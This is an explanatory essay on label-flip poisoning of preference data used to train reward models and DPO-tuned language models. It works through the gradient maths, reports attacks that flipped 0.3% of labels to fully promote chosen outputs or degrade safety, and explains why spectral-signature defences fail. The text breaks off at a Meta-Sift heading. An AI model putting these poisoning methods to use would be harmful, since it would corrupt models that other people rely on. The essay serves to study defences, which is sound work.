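# Why data-poisoning defences built for classification fail on preference data

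## How preference pairs train a model and what one flipped label does

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts some of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Most research on these attacks and on defences against them concerns classification, where a model learns to put each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Language models, recommendation systems and some robot controllers also learn from preference data, which people create by comparing two outputs and recording which one is better. Attackers can corrupt these records too.

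In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed a small share of preference records and got the trained model to favour outputs they chose. In the most extreme case, reversing only 0.3% of the records made the model favour those outputs every time. The defences they borrowed from classification stopped these attacks only partly or not at all. This is puzzling, because training on preferences is mathematically a kind of classification. The formulas show how similar the two are and what a single false record does to a model.

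### Preference pairs and scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation they must give tomorrow. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one quick practice run and picking the one or two points the audience should remember. Suppose an annotator reads both and chooses the warmer one. The prompt, the two answers and the recorded choice form a preference pair, with the warmer answer as the winner and the blunt one as the loser.

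Neither answer is wrong, and this is typical. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. An annotator who chose the blunt answer would not have made a mistake, only a less common choice. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues argue, nobody can check preference labels against a correct answer, and even a manual review cannot reliably tell a false label from an unusual taste. (The outputs need not be texts. Two movements of a simulated robot or two products in a shop make a pair just as well.)

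To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects choices with quality. Most of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of output A winning against output B depends only on the gap between their scores. In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (2025), slightly adapted:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

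Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it a 98% chance.

Two properties of this formula matter for the defences. First, it depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A preference label therefore carries no information about an output on its own, whereas a class label such as "this picture is a cat" does. Second, under the formula, honest people sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. With a gap of 2, they do so in about one comparison in eight, so even a perfectly clean dataset contains many labels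 that look wrong.

### From pairs to a trained model

The classic way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one linear layer on top, and it scores an answer with a single number. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

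For one pair with prompt x, winner W and loser L, the loss that the reward model's training tries to make small is

loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

where r(x, W) and r(x, L) are the scores that the model currently gives the two answers. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. If the winner leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If somebody has recorded the same pair the wrong way round, it is 2.13. Rafailov and colleagues describe this step as binary classification, and it is easy to see why: the input is a pair of answers, and the class is which of them won.

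The last stage needs a brake. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its scores without limit drifts into answers on which the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer written by the model, π is the policy (the language model, seen as a set of probabilities for each possible answer to each prompt), and π₀ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The same measure is handy for gauging the damage from poisoning: Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip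 Attacks*, report the divergence between the policy that clean data would have produced and the policy that they actually got. A policy distance of zero means no damage.

In this pipeline, the reinforcement-learning stage uses only the reward model's scores, never the labels themselves. An attacker's false labels can therefore affect the final model only by first distorting the reward model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes out the middle step. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any given reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀(y|x) is the reference policy's probability for answer y to prompt x. They turned this around and solved for the reward:

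r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is a normalising constant, practically impossible to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(W|x) / π₀(W|x)) − β log(π(L|x) / π₀(L|x)) )

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the winner's likelihood has grown more than the loser's. In DPO, the labels therefore train the policy directly.

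In both losses, we call the quantity inside σ the margin, z. It is positive when the model currently orders the pair as the label does, and negative when the model reverses that order. At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero.

Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, and about a million pairs for Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe from 2024. An attacker who controlled 1% of the Tülu 3 data would control about ten thousand pairs. Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the stage where developers shape what a model does when no answer is simply correct.

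### What attackers change and what they want

In a label flip, the attacker swaps the winner and loser in an existing pair and leaves the texts unchanged. Wu and colleagues consider this the realistic case because whoever runs the collection usually fixes the texts in advance, while the labels come from people nobody knows well. An attacker can sign up as an annotator, bribe annotators, or infect their devices. In the running example, the attacker marks the blunt answer as the winner.

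Injected pairs are new pairs that the attacker writes and adds to the dataset. Injection gives the attacker more freedom, because they choose the prompt and both answers, but it also leaves text that a defender can inspect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises theoretical work showing that an attacker who relies on injection may need a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset.

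A backdoor is defined by its result, however the attacker achieves it. The model behaves normally unless a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is in the prompt, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the planted behaviour. Much of the literature on defending classifiers is about finding triggers. Wu and colleagues set that literature aside in their own work because plain label flips involve no trigger.

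Attackers also have different goals. A promotion attack raises the learned score of chosen outputs relative to others, and a demotion attack lowers it. A seller might promote a product or demote a competitor's, and an opponent of vaccination might demote useful answers about vaccines. Wu and colleagues define success by how often the target output scores at least as high as another output drawn at random. Older work on flipped labels in classification mostly studied a cruder attack, which aims to make the model wrong as often as possible. Promotion and demotion can leave the model accurate on nearly everything else, so the defender can't rely on the most obvious warning sign, a drop in overall accuracy. A more ambitious attacker picks a whole policy in advance and flips labels so that training ends up near it.

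Defenders can respond in three ways. First, they can discard pairs with unusual features or an unusually high loss and train on the rest. This depends on a measurable difference between poisoned and clean pairs, except when defenders trim the pairs whose flips would matter most, which doesn't require guessing which labels are false. Second, they can keep all the pairs and change the training objective so that each false label does less harm, for example with a loss that allows for a certain share of wrong labels. Such a loss depends on an assumption about how the wrong labels arose, often that they are random. Third, they can limit each annotator's influence, by giving the same comparison to many annotators and taking the majority, or by capping how much of the data any one person labels. This works as long as most annotators on a given comparison are honest.

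### What one flip does to the gradient

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. Each pair contributes its own gradient, and each step uses their sum. So we can find the effect of a flipped label by comparing the pair's gradient under the right label with its gradient under the wrong one.

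Yang and colleagues, in an ICML paper on attacks, work this out for log-linear policies. Such a policy represents each answer y to a prompt x as a fixed list of numbers, its features ψ(x, y), and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ · ψ(x, y) is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters θ. One real example is a frozen language model that supplies the features to a single trainable layer.

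Define the difference vector v = ψ(x, W) − ψ(x, L), the features of the winner minus those of the loser. In the running example it might be large and positive on whatever features track warmth. The DPO margin of the pair is then

z = β(θ · v − b)

where b is a constant that comes from the reference policy. The loss is −log σ(z). Its slope with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), and z itself changes with θ at the rate βv. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the clean pair:

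clean: −β(1 − σ(z)) v

Since training steps against the gradient, the parameters move along +v, towards the features of the winner. Now flip the label. Winner and loser trade places, so v becomes −v and z becomes −z. Putting these into the same formula, and using 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z), gives

flipped: βσ(z) v

and the parameters move along −v, towards the features of the true loser. The change that the flip has caused is the second expression minus the first:

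βσ(z) v + β(1 − σ(z)) v = βv

The terms in σ sum to one, so the gradient shift caused by flipping a label does not depend on the current parameters. The shift is the same vector at every training step.

The total shift is fixed, but the split between the correct pull lost and the false pull gained changes during training. At z = 2, for example, the model already gives the true winner an 88% probability of being preferred. The flipped pair pulls towards the loser with weight 0.88, more than seven times the 0.12 with which the clean pair pulls towards the winner.

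| Margin z in the true order | Clean pair: weight towards the winner | Flipped pair: weight towards the true loser |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Rafailov and colleagues present this imbalance as a strength of DPO. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight, and in their experiments a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weighting makes sense for correctly labelled data, because a wrongly ordered pair is one that the model has yet to learn. But when a label is flipped, a model that has learned the true preference orders the pair wrongly according to that label, and the better it has learned the preference, the more weight the false label gets.

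Whether one flipped label changes the outcome depends on what other labels move the model along the same v. Suppose ten annotators compare the two presentation answers and an attacker flips one of the ten labels. Leaving aside all other data, training converges where the nine clean labels balance the flipped one, at σ(z) = 0.9, or a margin of about 2.2. The warm answer still scores higher, but by a smaller margin than without the flip. If only one annotator has judged the pair and the attacker flips that label, no other label counteracts it and the order reverses. Wu and colleagues note that comparisons commonly have very few annotators.

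In the log-linear case, Yang and colleagues show that flipping several labels shifts the gradient by β times the sum of the flipped pairs' difference vectors. Flipping a random 5% of the labels in a large dataset makes this sum roughly 5% of the sum over the whole dataset, so everything the model would have learned gets somewhat weaker but little of it reverses. If an attacker instead chooses pairs whose difference vectors point the same way, the shifts accumulate in that direction. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Because no feature vector in this analysis is longer than 1, a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so an attacker needs many flips to reach a target policy that conflicts strongly with the clean data.

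The flip impact of a pair is the length of the shift, β‖v‖. It grows with the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping a label reverses v but does not change its length, so a defender can compute the flip impact of every pair before training without knowing which labels are false.

Flipping a label in ordinary logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, also shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. That vector is the example's features, whereas for a preference pair it is the difference between two sets of features. The fixed shift therefore cannot by itself explain why defences that work on classifiers fail on preference data.

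The result also holds for the reward model in the RLHF pipeline if the model's scores are linear in the features, except that the shift is v, without the β. The result is less informative about the final policy, because reinforcement learning comes between the damaged scores and that policy, and how much of the error survives depends on the algorithm and the strength of the penalty.

For nonlinear policies, which include any language model trained in full, Yang and colleagues derive a weaker statement. The two weights still add up to one, but the fixed vector v gives way to the difference between two gradients:

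β(∇ log π(W|x) − ∇ log π(L|x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. This difference depends on the parameters and so moves as training proceeds. A pair whose flip would hardly have mattered at the start may matter a good deal later on, and a ranking of pairs by flip impact that a defender computes before training can be out of date by the end.

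## The label-flipping experiments on which the defences were tested

The exact result about flipped labels holds only for log-linear models. Wu and colleagues studied what well-chosen flips do to neural networks by attacking reward models in four domains. They then tested four defences developed for classification against their most effective attacks. They posted the paper in February 2024 and later published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

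### The attacker's task

The attacker may flip a limited number of labels and nothing else. They know all the preference pairs, or in some runs only some of them. In some runs they also know the reward model's design, but they never know the random values from which its training begins.

The attacker wants to move one outcome, the target, up or down the ranking. Wu and colleagues scored the outcomes with a reward model trained on clean data, then targeted the lowest-scoring one in promotion attacks and the highest-scoring one in demotion attacks.

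The success rate of a promotion is the share of randomly drawn outcomes that the target equals or beats in score after the poisoning. Before the attack, the target is at the bottom of the ranking and the success rate is close to zero. At 50%, the outcome that was the worst in the dataset scores as well as a typical one, and at 100% it has reached the top. In a demotion, the target starts at the top, and the success rate is the share of outcomes that score at least as high as the target after the poisoning.

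This measure has a weakness when used for language models. Wu and colleagues propose drawing the comparison outcomes from the dataset, where most answers are to different prompts from the target's. The Bradley-Terry loss never compares answers to different prompts, so the data only loosely determine which of them scores higher. Wu and colleagues also tested what the final language model does with a given prompt, which avoids this problem.

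### Choosing which labels to flip

Every set of flips produces a different trained model, and an attacker can't train them all. Yang and colleagues point out that even for log-linear policies, deciding whether any set of flips leads to a given target policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Attackers have to approximate, and Wu and colleagues tried two approximations.

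The gradient-based attacks treat each label as a number that can change slightly. The attacker estimates how a small change in each label would alter the trained parameters and, as a result, the gap between the target's score and the average score. The attacker repeats this from several random starting points, averages the estimates and flips the labels with the largest estimated effect. The estimate involves the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is enormous for large networks. One version of the attack took about 12 hours per run on the Atari games, and the method was infeasible for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

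The similarity-based attacks, which Wu and colleagues call rank-by-distance, are much simpler. To promote the target, the attacker flips the labels of pairs whose losers most resemble it, and to demote it, they flip pairs whose winners do. The attacker can measure resemblance by the distance between the outcomes' features, the distance between a trained model's internal representations of them, or the difference in their scores. In a promotion attack, the original losers all resemble the target, so the gradient shifts from the flips largely add up in its favour. The simplest version requires no knowledge of the model, and a dishonest annotator could probably carry out a rough version by eye.

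### Four domains

| Domain | What each pair compares | Training pairs | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | Two answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF-30k dataset, labelled for which is less harmful | About 30,000 | LLaMA-7B |
| MuJoCo, a physics simulator | Two 30-step movements of a simulated robot | 1,250 per environment | Small three-layer network |
| Atari | Two stretches of play in a video game, seen as images | Not reported | Network that processes images |
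| Amazon ratings | Two reviews of home and kitchen products | 4,500 | Linear model or three-layer network |

MuJoCo and Atari each comprise three environments. The MuJoCo ones are Reacher, Hopper and Walker2D, and the Atari ones are Pong, Breakout and Qbert.

In MuJoCo, the movement with the higher reward in the simulator always wins, so the clean data contain no disagreement. If anything, this should have helped the defender, because a false label stands out more when every other label is consistent. For Amazon, Wu and colleagues set each label by comparing the star ratings that came with two reviews. The language-model dataset differs from both because annotators looked at two outcomes and chose between them.

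### Results without a defence

| Setting | Attack | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, reward model | Promotion and demotion | 0.3% | 100% |
| Language model, after RLHF | Promotion | 1% / 3% / 5% | 93% / 93.5% / 99% |
| MuJoCo, Hopper | Promotion | 5% / 10% | Over 60% / about 90% |
| MuJoCo, Reacher and Walker2D | Promotion | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari | Promotion | 5% | Nearly 50% at best |
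| Amazon, neural reward model | Promotion and demotion | 1% / 5% | 60–70% / 100% |
| Amazon, linear reward model | Promotion and demotion | 10% | 100% |

In the language-model setting, 0.3% of the data is roughly 90 labels. After RLHF, Wu and colleagues instead measured how often the finished policy chose the target response to a prompt, and they picked that target at random rather than using the worst answer. Without an attack, the policy chose it less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore removed little of the error that the false labels had put into the reward model.

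Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in MuJoCo. In Hopper, a similarity-based attack demoted the best movement with nearly 100% success at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about a dozen pairs. Random flips had far less effect. Wu and colleagues tested them as a baseline in the first version of the paper and found the MuJoCo reward models quite robust to them, as the gradient analysis would predict.

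Gradient-based attacks worked better in MuJoCo at the higher poisoning rates, while similarity-based attacks worked better on Amazon with the neural reward model. The two performed about equally well in Atari promotion attacks. A defender therefore can't prepare for just one kind of flip pattern. Keeping the network or some of the data secret also gives little protection. In MuJoCo, attacks computed on a network of a different size worked about as well as those computed on the real one, and success declined slowly as the attacker saw less of the data.

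Of the two Amazon reward models, the neural network fitted 100% of its training labels and the linear model 92.3%, yet they were almost equally accurate on new pairs, at 92.3% and 91.5%. The attacker needed twice as many flips to reach full success against the linear model as against the network. A plausible reason is that a network flexible enough to fit every label also fits the false ones, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

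### Why test accuracy barely moved

Wu and colleagues measured stealth by test accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as their labels. Accuracy fell only slightly in all four domains, particularly at poisoning rates up to 5%.

If a test set has 500 pairs, as the Amazon one does, and each outcome appears in only one pair, moving the target outcome from the bottom of the ranking to the top can change the order of at most one pair, or 0.2% of the test set. Outcomes that resemble the target will move with it, so the real effect is larger, but it is still limited because most test pairs contain nothing like the target.

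Accuracy also ignores the margin between two scores, so a pair whose margin shrinks from 4 to 0.5 still counts as correct. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) showed that accuracy can hide much of the damage even from random flips. He trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average margin had halved once 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, and 33% for the larger, with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels reversed 11% of the models' preferences but lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy measures only the net effect of these reversals, so pairs a model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

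Wu and colleagues argue that people disagree so much about preferences that a loss of more than 10% in accuracy need not discredit a dataset, so even a visible drop might not alarm anyone. Statistical tests can detect corruption better than accuracy can. Wenbin Wu detected 10% corruption by comparing groups of trained models, but his methods require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

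### Why so few flips were enough for the language model

Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's full success with 0.3% of the labels flipped largely to the dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF-30k has a fairly limited set of prompts and answers, so many of the outcomes in its pairs are identical. An attacker can therefore flip the labels of a large group of answers similar to the target at once, which may leave few honest labels about similar answers to counteract the flipped ones.

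A bound that Yang and colleagues derived for log-linear DPO shows how much similarity can matter. Let B be the largest shift in the gradient that any single flip can cause, and let μ be the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). Then K flips together can shift the gradient by at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1))

With 90 flips, the bound rises from about 9.5B at μ = 0 to 90B at μ = 1. It doesn't apply directly to a fully trained LLaMA-7B, but it lends credibility to the explanation that 90 flips in a repetitive dataset can have the same effect as thousands of unrelated ones.

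Other evidence for redundancy comes from Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They took an existing attack and looked for a smaller set of flips intended to teach the model the same rewards. They needed 20–30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 pairs, and 8–13% fewer on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 74,000 pairs. On a dataset of fewer than 4,000 pairs, they found no reduction. An attacker has more ways to produce the same effect when there are more pairs for each feature of the model.

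Wu and colleagues did not test their explanation, for example by removing near-duplicates and repeating the attack. Until someone does, 0.3% is best treated as a result about this dataset, and I would not expect the same figure on a more varied one. The figure for the Amazon reviews, which are also text, was 5%, though the model and the amount of data differed too.

### How far the results carry

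Wu and colleagues repeated every experiment five times except the one on the language model, LLaMA-7B, which they ran once because it required so much computation. That experiment produced the most dramatic result, so there is no estimate of how much that result varies. LLaMA-7B dates from 2023 and is small by current standards.

The use of extreme targets is a smaller concern. Wu and colleagues note that lifting the worst outcome to the top is harder than lifting a mediocre one, so their success rates may understate what an attacker with a modest goal could do. They also found broadly similar results with five targets at once in the other three domains. But most real attackers would care about a particular product or topic, wherever it ranked, and the experiments provide little evidence of how many flips such an attack would take.

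Later studies have tried chosen label flips on newer or larger models, with different goals. Kusaka and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels so that models trained with DPO would write longer answers. The largest model, Llama-2-13B, wrote answers 25% longer than normal after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and 163% longer after training on HH-RLHF. The effect grew with model size on HH-RLHF but not on PKU-SafeRLHF. This fits with *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 language models on poisoned preference data and found that larger models were not always more resistant.

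Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closer to the stealth result in *SAFER*. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, using the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They then looked for safety-related features inside the models and flipped the labels of pairs in which the preferred answer was most clearly the safer one. Flipping at most 5% of the labels this way sharply reduced the models' scores on a safety benchmark but barely changed their scores on ordinary chat. Randomly flipping the same number of labels had little effect.

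However, the attacker's goal determines which pairs are most damaging to flip. Wenbin Wu found that flipping the 30% of labels with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. An attacker who wants general damage would therefore flip pairs with narrow margins, whereas Shi and colleagues did targeted damage by flipping pairs with a clear preference.

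These studies make it unlikely that the vulnerability is limited to one old model, but they leave the largest gap in the original design unfilled. Wu and colleagues ran no classification task alongside the preference tasks. Instead, they compared their defence results with what other researchers had reported for classifiers, using other datasets, other models and often a cruder attack. When a defence does worse here than its inventors reported, the cause may be the preference format, the precision of the attack or the repetitiveness of the data. To separate these causes, someone would have to promote a single target in a classification dataset with the same amount of repetition, then run the same defences on that dataset and the preference data.

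## Removing statistical outliers with spectral signatures

One of the four defences that Wu and colleagues borrowed from classification treats poisoned examples as statistical outliers. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced it for image classifiers, where it worked very well.

The test case was a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. The attacker takes 250 pictures of planes, puts a single grey pixel near the bottom right corner of each, labels them as birds and adds them to the training data. A network trained on this data still recognises ordinary images, but it classifies most planes with the grey pixel as birds.

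### How the defence finds poisoned images

The later layers of a trained network turn each image into features, from which the final layer picks a class. In the poisoned data the grey pixel is a strong clue that the label will be "bird", so training produces features that respond strongly to it. The altered planes then lie some distance from the real birds in feature space, although a person would hardly notice the pixel. The defender exploits this distance as follows:

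1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take all the training images with one label, such as "bird", and compute the features R(x) of each image x.
3. Centre the features by subtracting the average feature vector of that class from each of them.
4. Find the top singular vector u of the centred features, which is the direction along which they vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(x) − average) · u)², its squared distance from the average along u.
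6. Remove the images with the highest scores. If the attacker may have added up to 250 images to the class, remove one and a half times as many, or 375.
7. Repeat this for every class and train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The margin in step 6 removes at least 125 clean images, a tolerable loss from a class of 5,000. Step 1 is also necessary, because the signal was too weak to detect when Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the pixels.

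In the hardest reported case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after the removal step. The retrained network still gave the attacker's label to only 2% of the test images with the trigger, down from 74%. A network trained on clean data did so for 1.2% of them. In most other cases, at most a handful of poisoned images remained, and often none did. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92–93%.

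Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to test whether a more varied class would hide the poison. They then added altered images of cars labelled as pets, and the method removed all of them.

### How far apart the groups must lie

Suppose that a share ε of the images with some label is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the clean images and those of the poisoned ones. The covariance matrix of the class, which describes how much its features vary in each direction, is then

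(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term is the extra variation due to the gap between the groups, and it lies entirely along Δ. If the gap is wide enough, this term dominates, the top direction u turns towards Δ, and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this works if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition there is a cut-off distance from the average, measured along u, that fewer than a share ε of the clean images exceed and that fewer than a share ε of the poisoned images fall short of.

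| Share of the class that is poisoned | Distance between the group averages that the guarantee requires |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.3% | 45σ |

These distances are sufficient but not necessary. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. A rough calculation from the averages and singular values they report suggests that the poisoned images in their experiments lay closer to the clean ones than the guarantee requires. The exact figures are less informative than the trend, which is that rarer poison has to lie further from the clean data.

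Here ε is the poisoned share of one class, not of the whole dataset. The 250 altered planes make up 0.5% of CIFAR-10 but about 5% of the images labelled as birds, so checking each class separately makes the poison about ten times as concentrated. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models trained on program code, also computes a separate average for each label.

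### Poisoned images that escape

The method also fails on some attacks on image classifiers, which helps explain its failure on preference data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) designed poisoned images that keep their correct labels and don't visibly contain the trigger. They ran the spectral method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and told it which class to search. It flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned. In the best case, the method found almost half of the poisoned images. They attribute the failure to the small distance between poisoned and clean images in feature space.

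A more relevant test uses flipped labels without a trigger. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) relabelled 1,000 cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs, so that one in six "dogs" was a cat. They computed spectral scores from a network trained on this data and selected the 100 "dogs" with the lowest scores, which should have been the cleanest. About 17% of them were cats, no better than a random selection. When Zeng and colleagues instead gave random wrong labels to 20% of the whole dataset, the selected images contained only a fifth as many mislabelled images as a random selection would have.

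The difference probably arises partly because cats resemble dogs more than ships or trucks do, and because a network can learn a consistent error as if it were part of the class. The advantage on random flips did not carry over reliably to ImageNet, a dataset of larger and more varied photographs. On three ten-class subsets, the selections contained 82% to 123% of the poison expected by chance.

These results suggest that the success of Tran and colleagues depended heavily on the trigger, although selecting the lowest scores is not quite the same test as removing the highest ones. Human inspectors in the same study found 92% of randomly mislabelled images. But an image that looks out of place to a person, such as a cat among dogs, is not always an outlier along the one direction that the spectral method examines.

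### From classes to pairs

Preference data has no classes like "bird" in which to look for outliers. Wu and colleagues solved this by joining the two outcomes of each pair into one long vector, with the winner's features first and the loser's second. For text, the features were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a passage. All the pairs then form a single class in which the first outcome won, and a flipped pair has its two halves in the wrong order.

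Spectral signatures had no significant effect on the paper's strongest promotion and demotion attacks in the language-model setting. The method reduced the attacks' success only a little in MuJoCo and on the Amazon ratings, and in Atari it was the weakest of the three defences the paper discusses.

Disagreement between annotators can't fully explain the poor results, because the method achieved little even in MuJoCo, where the clean data contained no disagreement. Where annotators do disagree, honest but unusual preferences could still hide the false ones.

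The defence fails partly because preference data has only one class, so the defender can't concentrate the poison by separating the data into classes. The attack on the language model flipped 0.3% of the labels, so the poison makes up only 0.3% of that class. At that rate, the guarantee requires a gap of 45 standard deviations, compared with 11 for the altered planes. But the attacks on MuJoCo and Amazon used rates of up to 10%, similar to those in the image experiments, so rarity doesn't explain the failures there.

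### Why a reversed pair looks ordinary

In the running example, the blunt answer won in the flipped pair. Many honest annotators produce pairs like that too. The spectral method has very little signal to detect because of the geometry of the features.

Let a be the winner's features and b the loser's. The concatenated vector (a, b) contains the same information as the sum a + b and the difference v = a − b, since converting between them only rotates and rescales the data. A flip turns (a, b) into (b, a), which leaves the sum unchanged and turns v into −v, so any trace of the attack must be in the difference.

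The direction of greatest variation, however, will often lie mainly in the sum. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, which makes their embeddings similar. If a given feature has the same variance in winners and losers and a correlation of ρ between the two, then

variance of the sum / variance of the difference = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.8, the sum has nine times the variance of the difference. The top singular vector then mostly separates pairs by topic, such as presentations from cooking. To the extent that it does, flipping a label doesn't change the pair's score, and the defender removes pairs on unusual topics.

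A better-informed defender could discard the sums and analyse only the difference vectors. This runs into a more basic problem. The spread of a set of vectors around zero depends on the products vvᵀ, and for a flipped pair

(−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ

The average of these products therefore stays the same no matter which labels the attacker flips or how many. The flip impact defined by Yang and colleagues relies on the same symmetry.

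If the defender skipped the centring in step 3, the top direction and all the scores would be exactly the same for the poisoned data as for the clean data. With centring, a small difference appears, because the flips move the average m of the difference vectors. For a fixed average and direction, flipping a pair changes its score by

4(v · u)(m · u)

If honest preferences point both ways along u and largely cancel out, m · u is close to zero and the change is negligible.

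As a one-dimensional illustration with invented numbers, suppose the clean differences along u follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker flips a pair from 0.5 to −0.5, its distance from the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but almost half of the clean pairs lie further from the mean than that. If the attacker flips a random 5% of the pairs and the defender removes the 7.5% with the highest scores, the defender catches about one flipped pair in ten, compared with one in thirteen if the same number were removed at random.

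The separation condition leads to the same conclusion. When the attacker flips pairs at random, the flipped pairs average −m, so the gap between the groups is 2m, or 0.4 in this example. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the guarantee requires a gap of 11 standard deviations, so m would have to be 5.5. Practically every clean pair in such a dataset would point the same way along u, whereas 42% of them point the other way in this example.

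An attacker who flips labels around one target, as Wu and colleagues did, produces a tighter group of flipped pairs. A defender who finds this group learns that the pairs are similar, but not whether their labels are false. The same pairs formed an equally tight group before the attack, on the other side of zero and at the same distance from it, and a squared score hardly distinguishes the two positions.

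When Tran and colleagues added altered images of cars to the images labelled as cats, the top singular value of the class rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the length of its average feature vector barely changed. The poison spread the class's feature vectors in a new direction, and the spectral method measures that spread. Flipping preference labels, by contrast, moves only the average and leaves the spread around zero unchanged.

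The attack does its damage by moving the average difference vector. In a dataset of n pairs, the flips shift this average by −2/n times the sum of the flipped pairs' difference vectors. Yang and colleagues derived a gradient shift for log-linear DPO that is proportional to the same sum. In step 3, the defender subtracts the average from every pair's difference vector before looking for outliers.

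This argument doesn't depend on placing the winner first. If a defender left the outputs in their original order and analysed the pairs won by output A separately from those won by output B, the flipped pairs in each group would still be mirror images of clean ones.

Flipping a label can also reverse a vector's sign in two-class classification, if the labels are +1 and −1 and each example's features are multiplied by its label. The average of these vectors is large when a well-trained classifier's features keep the classes, such as birds and planes, far apart, so a mislabelled example lies far from the rest of its assigned class. Difference vectors between the text embeddings of preferred and rejected responses probably have a smaller average and overlap heavily with their negatives, because general text embeddings aren't trained to separate the two kinds of response.

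The defender could try to increase the separation by taking features from the poisoned reward model, which would also be closer to the original method, but this may not help. A model flexible enough to fit the false labels scores the recorded winner of a flipped pair above the loser, just as it does for a clean pair, so the flipped pairs would lie on the same side as the clean ones in the features that determine the score. Something similar may have happened with the cats that Zeng and colleagues relabelled as dogs.

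### Selecting a clean subset with Meta-Sift

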